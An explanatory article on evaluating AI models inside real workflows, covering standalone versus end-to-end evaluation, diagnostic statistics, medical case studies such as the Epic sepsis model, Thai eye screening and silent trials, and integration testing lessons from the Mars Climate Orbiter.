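# Evaluating AI models inside the workflows where they are used

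## Models, systems and workflows: what is being evaluated

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) model means measuring how well it performs a task. Developers usually rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of prepared inputs with known correct answers, and publish the share that the model gets right. Hospitals, software companies and other organisations then use the model under different conditions. Inputs arrive late or incomplete, other software processes them before they reach the model, and a person with little time decides what to do with the output. Evaluation inside the workflow measures performance under those conditions, including whether the organisation gets the result it wanted. Much of the evidence on how far the two measurements differ comes from medicine and from research on software agents.

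In a program that flags suspicious chest X-rays, the *model* is the trained algorithm alone. It takes a digital image as input and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is higher when the image more closely resembles those of patients with lung cancer. Other software fetches the image from the hospital's archive, compares the number with a threshold and puts a mark on a screen. The *system* is the model together with this software and its data feeds. The *operator* is the person who receives the output and decides what to do with it, in this case the radiologist. The *workflow* includes the system, the radiologist and everything else that affects what happens after an image is marked, such as the rule about who telephones the patient and the number of free CT slots that week.

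Suppose the hospital adds an agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps using software tools. It might read the radiologist's report, look up earlier scans and book a follow-up. A language model only produces text, so it needs a *harness* (also called a scaffold), which is software that assembles the text the model receives, carries out the searches and bookings specified in the model's output, and determines when to stop. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, notes that a test of "an agent" is a test of the harness and model together. The guide uses "evaluation harness" only for the software that runs and grades the tests.

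A *standalone evaluation* scores the model's outputs on prepared inputs, with no operator and no real-world consequences. For the X-ray program, this means running the model on a few thousand stored images with known diagnoses and counting how often it is right and wrong. This is cheap and repeatable, and it suits a comparison of two models because everything else stays the same. An *end-to-end evaluation* measures what the workflow achieves with the model in place, from real input to outcome. For the X-ray program, it measures how many patients with lung cancer start treatment earlier, or live longer, than they would have without the program. That result depends on the whole workflow, including the radiologist and the available CT slots, so it may not hold at another hospital that buys the same software.

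The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a similar distinction for software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) treats standalone and clinical performance as separate assessments, and recommends that manufacturers describe their proposed clinical workflow. Its companion, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), defines the aim of a clinical assessment as showing that the device is safe and effective when used by its intended user. Performance with a clinician may depend on whether the marks appear during the first reading or only after it, on their number, size and shape, and on what the clinician knows about the abnormalities the software targets.

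However, the FDA's clinical assessment does not have to be end-to-end. Its rules for one class of these devices require evidence that the device improves readers' performance, and a manufacturer may gather this evidence in a laboratory. Such a study includes the operator but leaves out the patient's later care. The agency acknowledges that a laboratory can hardly reproduce the clinical environment, but it also says that a field test may be impractical when a disease is so rare that the study would need too many patients.

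### The basic measures

Suppose 1,000 people have a chest X-ray and 20 of them have lung cancer. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. If it flags 18 of the 20, sensitivity is 90%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. If it leaves 882 of the other 980 unflagged, specificity is also 90%, and the remaining 98 are false alarms. The radiologist has 116 flagged images, of which 18 show cancer, so the *positive predictive value*, the share of flags that are correct, is about 16%.

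The positive predictive value surprises people who have read only the sensitivity and specificity. Those two measures each describe one group of patients, so they do not depend on the sizes of the groups, whereas positive predictive value depends on them heavily. If a developer assembles a test set with 200 cancers among 1,000 images, the same model produces 180 correct flags and 80 false ones. Its positive predictive value is then 69%, while in the clinic fewer than one in six of its flags are correct.

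All three figures also change with the threshold. Lowering it catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold, and the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. But a hospital runs the program at one threshold, and two models with the same AUC can perform quite differently at that threshold.

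The usual measure for agents is the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. Anthropic recommends checking the final state of the environment to decide whether an attempt succeeded. For example, an agent that says it has booked a flight has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic calls this final state the "outcome", which is narrower than the medical sense of recovery or survival. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, developers also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k do. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%.

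The 42% holds only if every task has the same 75% chance of success. An agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and succeeds half the time at the rest also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is 56%. Pass^k is the relevant measure when nobody is there to pick out the good attempt.

Studies that compare a workflow with and without the model often report an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose 30 of 100 patients get a follow-up scan within a month with the program, and 20 of 100 without it. The odds are 30/70 and 20/80, so the odds ratio is about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. When an event is this common, the odds ratio is noticeably larger than the ratio of the two frequencies, which here is 1.5.

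A *confidence interval* shows how much chance could have moved a figure. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The interval for the odds ratio of 1.7 runs from about 0.9 to 3.3, so the result is compatible with the program having made no difference. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, it would run from 1.4 to 2.1. Standalone scores need intervals too. If a model flags 18 of 20 cancers, that result is compatible with a true sensitivity from roughly 70% to 97%.

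### A chain of five links

A model with high sensitivity may help only a small share of patients. Suppose that 1,000 people at a hypothetical hospital have a lung cancer that an X-ray could reveal. The system receives a usable image for 80% of them. The model flags 90% of the cancers in those images, a radiologist sees 70% of these alerts, someone acts on 60% of the alerts seen, and 50% of the actions help the patient. Multiplying the five shares gives 0.151, so about 15% of the patients benefit, even though the model's sensitivity is 90%.

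| Link | Share that passes | Patients left of 1,000 | Patients helped if this share alone rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image is usable | 80% | 800 | 170 |
| Model flags the cancer | 90% | 720 | 168 |
| Radiologist sees the alert | 70% | 504 | 173 |
| Someone acts on it | 60% | 302 | 176 |
| The action helps | 50% | 151 | 181 |

The multiplication is valid only if each share is conditional on the steps before it. In symbols, with the bar read as "given":

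P(benefit) = P(usable) × P(flagged | usable) × P(seen | usable, flagged) × P(acted on | usable, flagged, seen) × P(helped | all four).

Published or audited figures often have a different denominator. Suppose the hospital's audit finds that 60% of *all* alerts for real cancers, including those nobody saw, lead to action. The 60% then already includes the loss from unseen alerts, so multiplying by 70% as well would count that loss twice and give 15% instead of the correct 22%.

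The cases that reach each step can also differ from the cases a study measured. If most alerts are false, an audit of how many alerts radiologists open will mostly reflect how they handle false alarms, and they could open a higher or lower share of the alerts for real cancers. Sensitivity measured on clean, typical images may not hold for the images that this hospital's machines produce. If the cancers that get through all four earlier steps are mainly large and advanced, a treatment success rate from patients with early disease will be too high for the last step.

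The right-hand column of the table shows how much each improvement raises the total. The links are multiplied together, so the total rises in the same proportion as the link that improves. Moving the model from 90% to 100% raises the result by a ninth, from 151 patients to 168, which is the most that work on the model alone can achieve. Raising the last link by ten points, from 50% to 60%, increases the result by a fifth. The difficulty of each improvement is a separate question, and it may be far easier to change how an alert appears on a screen than to make a treatment work better.

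The 15% includes patients whose cancer the radiologist would have found without the program, so the program's own contribution is smaller. Only a comparison with care without the program can show how much smaller. The 15% also leaves out patients without cancer, for whom a false alarm leads to a needless scan or biopsy if someone acts on it.

In this chain, every step after the model can only lose cases, because a case that drops out never comes back. In real workflows, later steps can also correct the model's errors, so the whole workflow can do better than the model alone. A radiologist may find a tumour that the model missed or dismiss a false mark, and a harness may check an answer and have the model try again.

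Studies in medicine have found both good and poor results when people work with language models. *Accountability for large language models in health care* (Mourão and Juliasse, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models alone identified the right medical conditions 94.9% of the time. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of responses, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. In the trial behind *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists judged that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (statements without a basis in the patient's data), but the cardiologists who oversaw the model caught most of them, and the combination made fewer errors overall. One plausible reason for the difference is that the cardiologists had the training to recognise a wrong answer.

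The harness can also raise or lower a score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites swings of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models. Researchers have begun to measure the harness's effect separately from the model's. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores among the model, the harness, the fit between them and differences between repeated runs.

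### How much published evaluation is standalone

In January 2026 ARISE, a research network based at Stanford and Harvard, published a survey of the most influential clinical AI studies of the previous year. *State of Clinical AI Report* (Goh, Rodman and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the capability of models is accelerating while evidence of real clinical impact remains limited. Much of this judgement rests on an earlier review by Bedi and colleagues of more than 500 studies of language models in health care. Nearly half of those studies tested models on medical exam-style questions, and 5% used data from real patients, according to *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), a summary of the survey for Stanford's medical school.

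Exam scores can be an unreliable measure even of how well a model answers exam questions. In another experiment that Handler describes, researchers altered multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer became "none of the other answers". The questions required the same medical reasoning, yet the accuracy of leading models fell, in some cases by more than a third. The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones may well do better on the altered questions, but the study designs stay useful for longer.

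In a newer and much larger review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. They found 1,704 studies with exam-style tasks, 1,857 with simulated scenarios and 1,048 with real patient data. Studies with real patient data made up 23% of the total, compared with 5% in the earlier review. The two reviews cover different periods and sorted their studies by different methods, so the difference is only a rough measure of progress.

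Running a model over old patient records and scoring its answers is a standalone evaluation, not an end-to-end one, even though the data are real. The 1,048 studies are therefore an upper limit on how many followed a model through to real patients' outcomes, and only 19 of them were prospective randomized trials. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30. At about that size, the interval around a 90% score spans more than 20 points.

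Public evidence on commercial devices is similarly thin. Goh and colleagues report that, among the FDA's summaries of 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023, 53% gave no sample size and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. A manufacturer may have evidence that the public summary omits, but a hospital choosing a product cannot weigh it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites an analysis of authorisations through 2024 in which randomised trials supported only 2.4% of the devices that had any clinical study.

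Convenience explains part of this. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* that medical exams are the most available tests because they are easy to compile, download and run. A trial needs patients, staff and months of waiting. Even so, researchers are running more trials, at least in medical imaging, where Stanford HAI counted 417 papers reporting prospective trials in 2024 and 536 in 2025.

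## The inputs a model receives in use

A test set contains inputs that somebody has already collected, checked and formatted, but in use, people and machines have to produce each input first. When a woman attends breast screening, a radiographer takes four X-ray views and the scanner converts the raw signal into images. Other software finds the images in the archive, checks that none is missing, removes the woman's name and passes the pixel values to the model as an array of numbers. Any of these steps can go wrong, and a benchmark score does not cover such failures.

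How well an input is captured depends on the device and the person operating it. The Hospitalist reported a comparison of clinics that photographed the retina to screen for damage from diabetes. In specialty clinics, where trained photographers took the pictures, 14.5% were too poor to assess, compared with 42.5% in primary care, where medical assistants took them. In heart ultrasound, a flawed picture may look acceptable. An off-axis view distorts the shape of the heart's chambers and biases the measurements, as Tupu, Tudor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound*. Some newer ultrasound software scores each frame and prompts the operator to move the probe.

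Many systems then run a quality check and reject inputs that fail it. Google's breast screening software does not process images smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, examinations with missing or extra views, or examinations of women with implants, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). A sensitivity figure that covers only accepted inputs can therefore overstate how much disease a product finds. Suppose a model finds 90% of the disease in gradable retinal photos, and that diseased eyes produce ungradable photos as often as healthy ones. It then finds 77% of all cases at the specialty clinics above and 52% in primary care, and the remaining cases have to be diagnosed another way.

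Models that use hospital records must handle missing fields, because a test that nobody has ordered has no result. The software can fill the gap with a typical value, reuse an old one or withhold the score. Without a blood count, the current version of a widely used US model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour. It therefore could not have warned anyone about the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at four US health systems that met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

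Stored records also tend to hide delays. A record may show a blood sample from 9:00 next to its result, even if the laboratory did not enter the result until 11:00. A test on such records can give the model the result two hours earlier than it would be available in use.

The last step is putting the input into a format the model can use. Eight of the nine breast screening services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed moved cases through the workflow on paper, which the software cannot read. With a chatbot, the user's wording is the input. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* attributes the poor results that members of the public got from language models to how they wrote their prompts.

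### Eye screening in Thai clinics

An early and well-known field study of these problems took place in Thai clinics, where nurses screened patients for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can end in blindness. The nurses photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the images to an ophthalmologist. Some nurses assessed the images better than others, and confirmation could take up to 10 weeks. Google's deep learning system was about 90% accurate in the laboratory and could return a result in 10 minutes, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

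*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how 11 clinics used the system. Over eight months, the researchers visited the clinics, interviewed nurses and watched them carry out screenings. They found that the model required better images than clinics with few resources could reliably produce. Lighting differed between clinics, and some photos were blurred or had dark areas. The system rejected some of these as ungradable, which frustrated nurses who disagreed. Slow internet connections were another obstacle, because the system could not start its analysis, which takes minutes, until the image arrived.

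At first, the study's rules sent every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist. Because the quality check was cautious, some patients had to travel, miss a day's work and worry about a possible false positive, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. During the study, the team kept the model the same but changed the rule so that eye specialists first reviewed the ungradable images alongside the patient's records. Beede also reports that the model helped nurses identify a positive result with confidence on the spot and refer the patient sooner. The fieldwork had no comparison group, so it explains how these effects came about but does not measure how many patients were better or worse off.

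Later results were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a prospective study of 7,651 patients in a national screening programme. The system's accuracy was 94.7%, against 93.5% for retina specialists reading the same images, a difference that could be due to chance. The system's sensitivity was significantly higher than the specialists' 84.8%, and its specificity was almost the same. Practical obstacles remained, however. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, listed slow internet, camera and operator faults, and the lack of a shared standard for exchanging retinal images. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) found evidence on the tool, now called ARDA, from four countries, but none from after it went on the market.

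### The Epic Sepsis Model

Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival from sepsis, so hospitals want a warning before the condition is obvious. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model uses data in each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

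In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. They compared its scores for 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with whether the patient developed sepsis, which happened in 2,552 stays. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of its flags were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged 843 sepsis cases, but in 660 of them the patient received timely antibiotics anyway. An alert had the clearest chance of speeding up treatment in the other 183, which were 7% of all sepsis cases.

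In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap between the two AUCs to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill in different ways, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's view, Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and it would not change the AUC.

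### How clinicians' suspicions enter the data

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 14:00 and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Both orders appear in the record immediately. A model that uses them as inputs raises its score at 14:15, and at 15:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test on stored records counts this as a warning 45 minutes before onset, although the doctor acted first. Researchers use the term *label leakage* when inputs contain information about the answer because someone has already worked it out.

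The first Epic model used antibiotics as an input. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of its performance came from this kind of information. For each of 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs. The strictest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as the first sign that clinicians were treating or testing for sepsis.

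| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than random scoring. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria, so the middle row still includes many scores generated after clinicians already suspected sepsis.

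Leakage explains only part of the fall. Models also do worse early in a stay because they have less data of any kind. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though by less than Epic's. They also grouped patients by how much data was available, and Epic's model did worse before treatment in every group. The method may also have lowered the last figure slightly. Patients with sepsis lose most of their scores at the early cut-off, while untreated patients keep theirs until discharge, and the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

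An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had published on the same model's positive effect on patients in different workflows. The Michigan result does not rule that out, because an alert might still prompt a team that already suspects sepsis to act sooner. But it undermines the idea that the model finds patients whom clinicians have not yet noticed.

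Even the formal time of onset may be too late a target for a model to predict. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis. A model that predicts sepsis several hours before the patient meets that definition could still alert later than these clinicians would have started treatment.

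Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, with the old version running hidden in the background on the same patients. Depending on the site, the new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the new version's AUC was 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, it was ahead of the clinicians by a median of between 1.4 and 7.1 hours. The new version therefore improved where the first had failed, although the study did not measure whether patients did better. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one.

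One remaining weakness is that staff could see the model's alerts during testing. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to do both, and the alert would then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion unlikely.

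### Prevalence and other local differences

With the threshold set at each site to catch 60% of cases, the new version's positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%. Positive predictive value varies partly with prevalence, the share of people who have the condition, as in the chest X-ray example.

The general formula for positive predictive value (PPV) is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

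If a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 67% of the people it flags are ill when prevalence is 20%, and 14% when prevalence is 2%. The calculation is easier in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of illness by sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which here is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1 at 20% prevalence and from 1:49 to 8:49 at 2%, where most flagged people are healthy. A hospital that knows its own prevalence can work this out before buying a model.

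The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, but they often differ. After exclusions, 4.1% of the Michigan patients in the four-site study had sepsis, compared with 1.8% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. MetroHealth still had the higher positive predictive value, 20% compared with 13% at Michigan. Lower prevalence on its own reduces that value, but specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and only 83% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performs better on patients who arrive with sepsis than on complex patients who develop it in hospital. The score threshold that identified 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so one hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold.

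Pooled results from other tools also tend to be worse on new patients. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* combines studies of software that looks for heart attacks in electrocardiograms. Pooled sensitivity was 92.3% in studies of stored recordings and 66.2% in prospective studies, and positive predictive value was 80% and 48%, respectively. Because the two groups contain different studies, some of the gap may be due to differences in software and patients rather than the move to live use.

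A hospital can first test a model on its own stored cases. Before introducing Transpara, a commercial program for reading mammograms, Sarah Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York compared it with the vendor's benchmarks, as AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) reports. The program should, by the vendor's figures, rate more than 90% of detected cancers as elevated risk. It met that benchmark on 200 such examinations, rating 73% as high risk and 19% as intermediate. But the total fell from 92% to about 80% when the researchers also required the program to mark the right place in the breast. A radiologist who looks where the program points needs this stricter measure. In a second set of 200 examinations, in which radiologists had missed a cancer, the program rated 36% as high risk.

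### Silent trials

A check on stored cases leaves out the live data feed, which a *silent trial* includes. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the system on real inputs as they arrive but hides the output from the people who make decisions. Engineers connect the system to the hospital's data and set when it must produce each output. The system stores each output with the time, and staff work as usual. Once the outcomes are known, the researchers compare the outputs with what happened to the patients, with the clinicians' own decisions and with the system's earlier scores on stored data. They can also count the inputs that never arrived or that the system could not process. Researchers at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts length of stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric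 cardiology* describes six months of hidden predictions, made on admission, for 1,052 admissions.

In a silent test, nobody sees the model's output, so it cannot prompt an order that then makes the prediction count as correct. Silent testing would have removed this weakness from the test of Epic's second version. Wong and colleagues considered testing both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

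Kelly and colleagues ran a silent trial of Google's breast screening software at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024. They had first tested it on stored mammograms from 115,973 women. The software found 54% of cancers, counting those that appeared up to 39 months later, while the first human reader found 44%. Its specificity was slightly lower than the reader's. For the live system, they set thresholds using data from around 2016. The software then flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%.

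The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the stored and the live data, so the software still ranked cases as well as before, but the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Kelly and colleagues attribute this to several changes over the eight years, including new scanners and human readers who had become more selective. There were already signs of the scanner problem in the stored data, where the software flagged 10.9% of images from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% from an older one. After about two weeks the team reset the thresholds, aiming for a flag rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The first service met that target, with 6.7% against 4.7%, but the second missed it, with 10% against 4.7%. If the software had been making real decisions, the original thresholds would have sent many more women's images for further review.

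Text inputs can shift as well. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that reads cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. On 263 stored notes, the agent detected current side effects with an F1 score of 0.92 (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a number between 0 and 1). In a silent trial on 884 new notes from May to July 2025, it scored 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones. The trial scores pool three kinds of label (severity, cause and certainty), so they are not exactly comparable with the earlier 0.92. But the score for cause alone also fell, from at least 0.92 to 0.77, which suggests the decline is real. Gallifant and colleagues think new note templates, a wider mix of patients and different writing habits were probably responsible,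 though they did not test these separately. The agent used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed, and a stronger model's score might fall less.

It is still hard to establish the right answer in a silent trial. In London, a flag from the software alone did not lead to extra tests. If the software flagged a woman whose cancer the readers missed, the flag would have counted as a false alarm until the cancer was found. Trials for rare conditions also need to be long. Only 73 of the 9,266 women in the analysis had a cancer that screening detected, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that comparing performance within one subgroup would take 150 to 200 such cases.

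A silent trial also cannot show how people respond to the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent use can reveal diagnostic performance, technical reliability and processing speed, but cannot directly establish whether pathologists would save time. Clinicians who can see a score may order different tests or treat earlier, and their orders then become inputs to the next score. The results of a silent trial therefore describe data that the system has not yet influenced.

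Hospitals have little guidance on how to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 eligible studies published from 2015 to 2025, but no formal guidelines for running such trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes large differences in how researchers ran the trials and what they measured, so a claim that a product passed a silent trial means little without the protocol.

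## Connecting a model to other software

Before a hospital can run even a silent trial, engineers have to connect the model to the image archive, the patient record and the screen where the output appears. Any of these connections can fail even if the software on both sides works. Engineers had methods for finding such failures long before they built systems around learned models, and most still apply.

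### The V-model and the levels of testing

Systems engineers often draw a project as a letter V. Going down the left side, they turn users' needs into requirements for the whole system, a design that divides it into parts, and then a detailed specification of each part. They build the parts at the bottom. Going up the right side, they join the parts into larger and larger assemblies and test each one against the document at the same height on the left. As Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues explain in *Vee Life Cycle Model*, they also hold reviews during assembly to confirm that the parts fit together and that there is evidence for every requirement.

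The table shows the four levels of testing in the *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2019) from ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers. The defects are invented examples for the chest X-ray program.

| Level | What testers examine | Matching document | A defect they might find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component (unit) | One part alone | Detailed specification | The resizing code crops the edge of the lung |
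| Integration | The exchange between parts | Design | The archive sends pixel values on a different scale from the one the model needs |
| System | The whole product, on complete tasks | System requirements | A mark lands on the wrong patient's image when two arrive together |
| Acceptance | Whether users can do their work with it | Users' needs | The mark appears after the radiologist has signed the report |

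A standalone evaluation of a model is a component test. An end-to-end evaluation goes beyond even acceptance testing, which can show that radiologists can use a program but not that patients live longer.

Testing the lowest level of integration first saves money. NASA advises its engineers to find as many errors as possible at that level, when a design change still affects little else. ISTQB recommends joining a few parts at a time, because the more parts are joined at once, the harder a defect is to trace.

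### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because two programs on the ground used different units. The spacecraft kept itself steady with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to slow them down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. One program calculated the strength of the push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators' software used to work out the spacecraft's path.

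The file contained values in pound-force seconds, but the interface specification required newton-seconds, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software, which treated the values as newton-seconds, underestimated every push by a factor of about 4.45. The thruster firings also happened 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because sunlight pressed unevenly on the spacecraft's lopsided solar array.

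The navigators had planned a first pass 226 km above Mars. Later calculations with the corrected figures put it at 57 km, below the 80 km minimum the spacecraft needed to survive. The thruster figures were correct in pounds, and the navigation software would have handled newton-seconds properly. The program that produced the thruster figures would have passed a test against expected values in pounds.

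The navigators had chances to catch the error in flight. For the first four months, format errors made the file unusable, and they estimated the pushes themselves after emails from the contractor. Within about a week of starting to use the repaired file in April, they could see that its figures were too low. But they could measure speed directly only along the line from Earth to the spacecraft, and most of each push was at right angles to that line. The spacecraft also calculated its own changes in velocity, in the right units, and sent them to Earth. The navigation team learned of these data only long after launch, and NASA's investigators thought that an early comparison might have exposed the problem.

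The investigators also found that the developers had not used the interface specification properly in testing, and saw no sign that the thruster software had been tested end to end. In NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory says that people make errors, and that the real problem was the team's failure to check the whole process and catch this one.

### Why learned components are harder to test

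The orbiter's engineers at least had a document that gave the correct unit. A model has no equivalent specification for most of what it does. Developers can state exactly how resizing code should treat every pixel, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show lung cancer, which is why developers train a model to detect it. Breck, Cai and colleagues write in *The ML Test Score* that a basic difficulty in testing models is that their predictions are hard to specify in advance.

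Learned components also depend on each other in ways that ordinary software is designed to avoid. Sculley, Holt and colleagues summarised their experience at Google as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" in their 2015 paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. During training, a model learns how much weight to give each input in light of all the others, so changing one input may change the best weights for the rest.

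Correcting an error in a model's input data can make the model less accurate. Suppose a laboratory analyser has always reported one blood value 10% too high, and a hospital trained its sepsis model on those results. The model's risk estimates are then based on the inflated values. After a technician recalibrates the analyser, its results are more accurate but lower, so the model underestimates the risk for patients whose values are high. An integration test that checks only format and units will not detect the problem.

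Sculley and colleagues describe two arrangements that make such changes riskier. In the first, a team that needs a slightly different model trains a small one to correct the old one's output. If other teams then add corrections on top of that, an improvement to the original model can disrupt all the corrections. In the second, people start using a model's output without telling its developers. For example, a scheduling office might take X-ray scores from a log file to decide who gets an early CT slot. A new version of the model with a different spread of scores would then change the queue without anyone intending it.

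In 2017, Breck and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist of 28 tests and monitoring needs for machine learning systems in use. One of these, as Bajaj (2017) explains in *What's your ML Test Score?*, is to confirm that the inputs computed in live use match those computed for training. Two teams often write these calculations separately, so a small difference in rounding or handling missing values can go unnoticed.

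Testing across connections is still uneven in 2026. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) surveys research that uses language models to build and run the hardware and software that AI runs on, from chip design to power management. Most of the methods work within a single stage, and for several hand-offs, nobody has tested one stage's output in the next. Exceptions include two projects that tested AI-written chip-level code inside the software that serves models to users. The survey covers published research, so companies may test more than it shows.

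ISTQB's advice to join a few parts at a time also applies to updates. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system that detects fake medical images and improves itself while in use. In one run, it accepted seven changes in a single round, each safe on its own. It then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fake ones, whereas it had previously been better at recognising fakes. It had still not recovered ten rounds later.

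### Steps in series

Many tasks consist of steps that must all succeed, and an agent may alternate between generating output and calling tools dozens of times. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 60% of the time if each step is 95% reliable. A fifty-step task with 99% reliable steps also succeeds about 60% of the time. To complete 95% of ten-step tasks, a team needs each step to be about 99.5% reliable.

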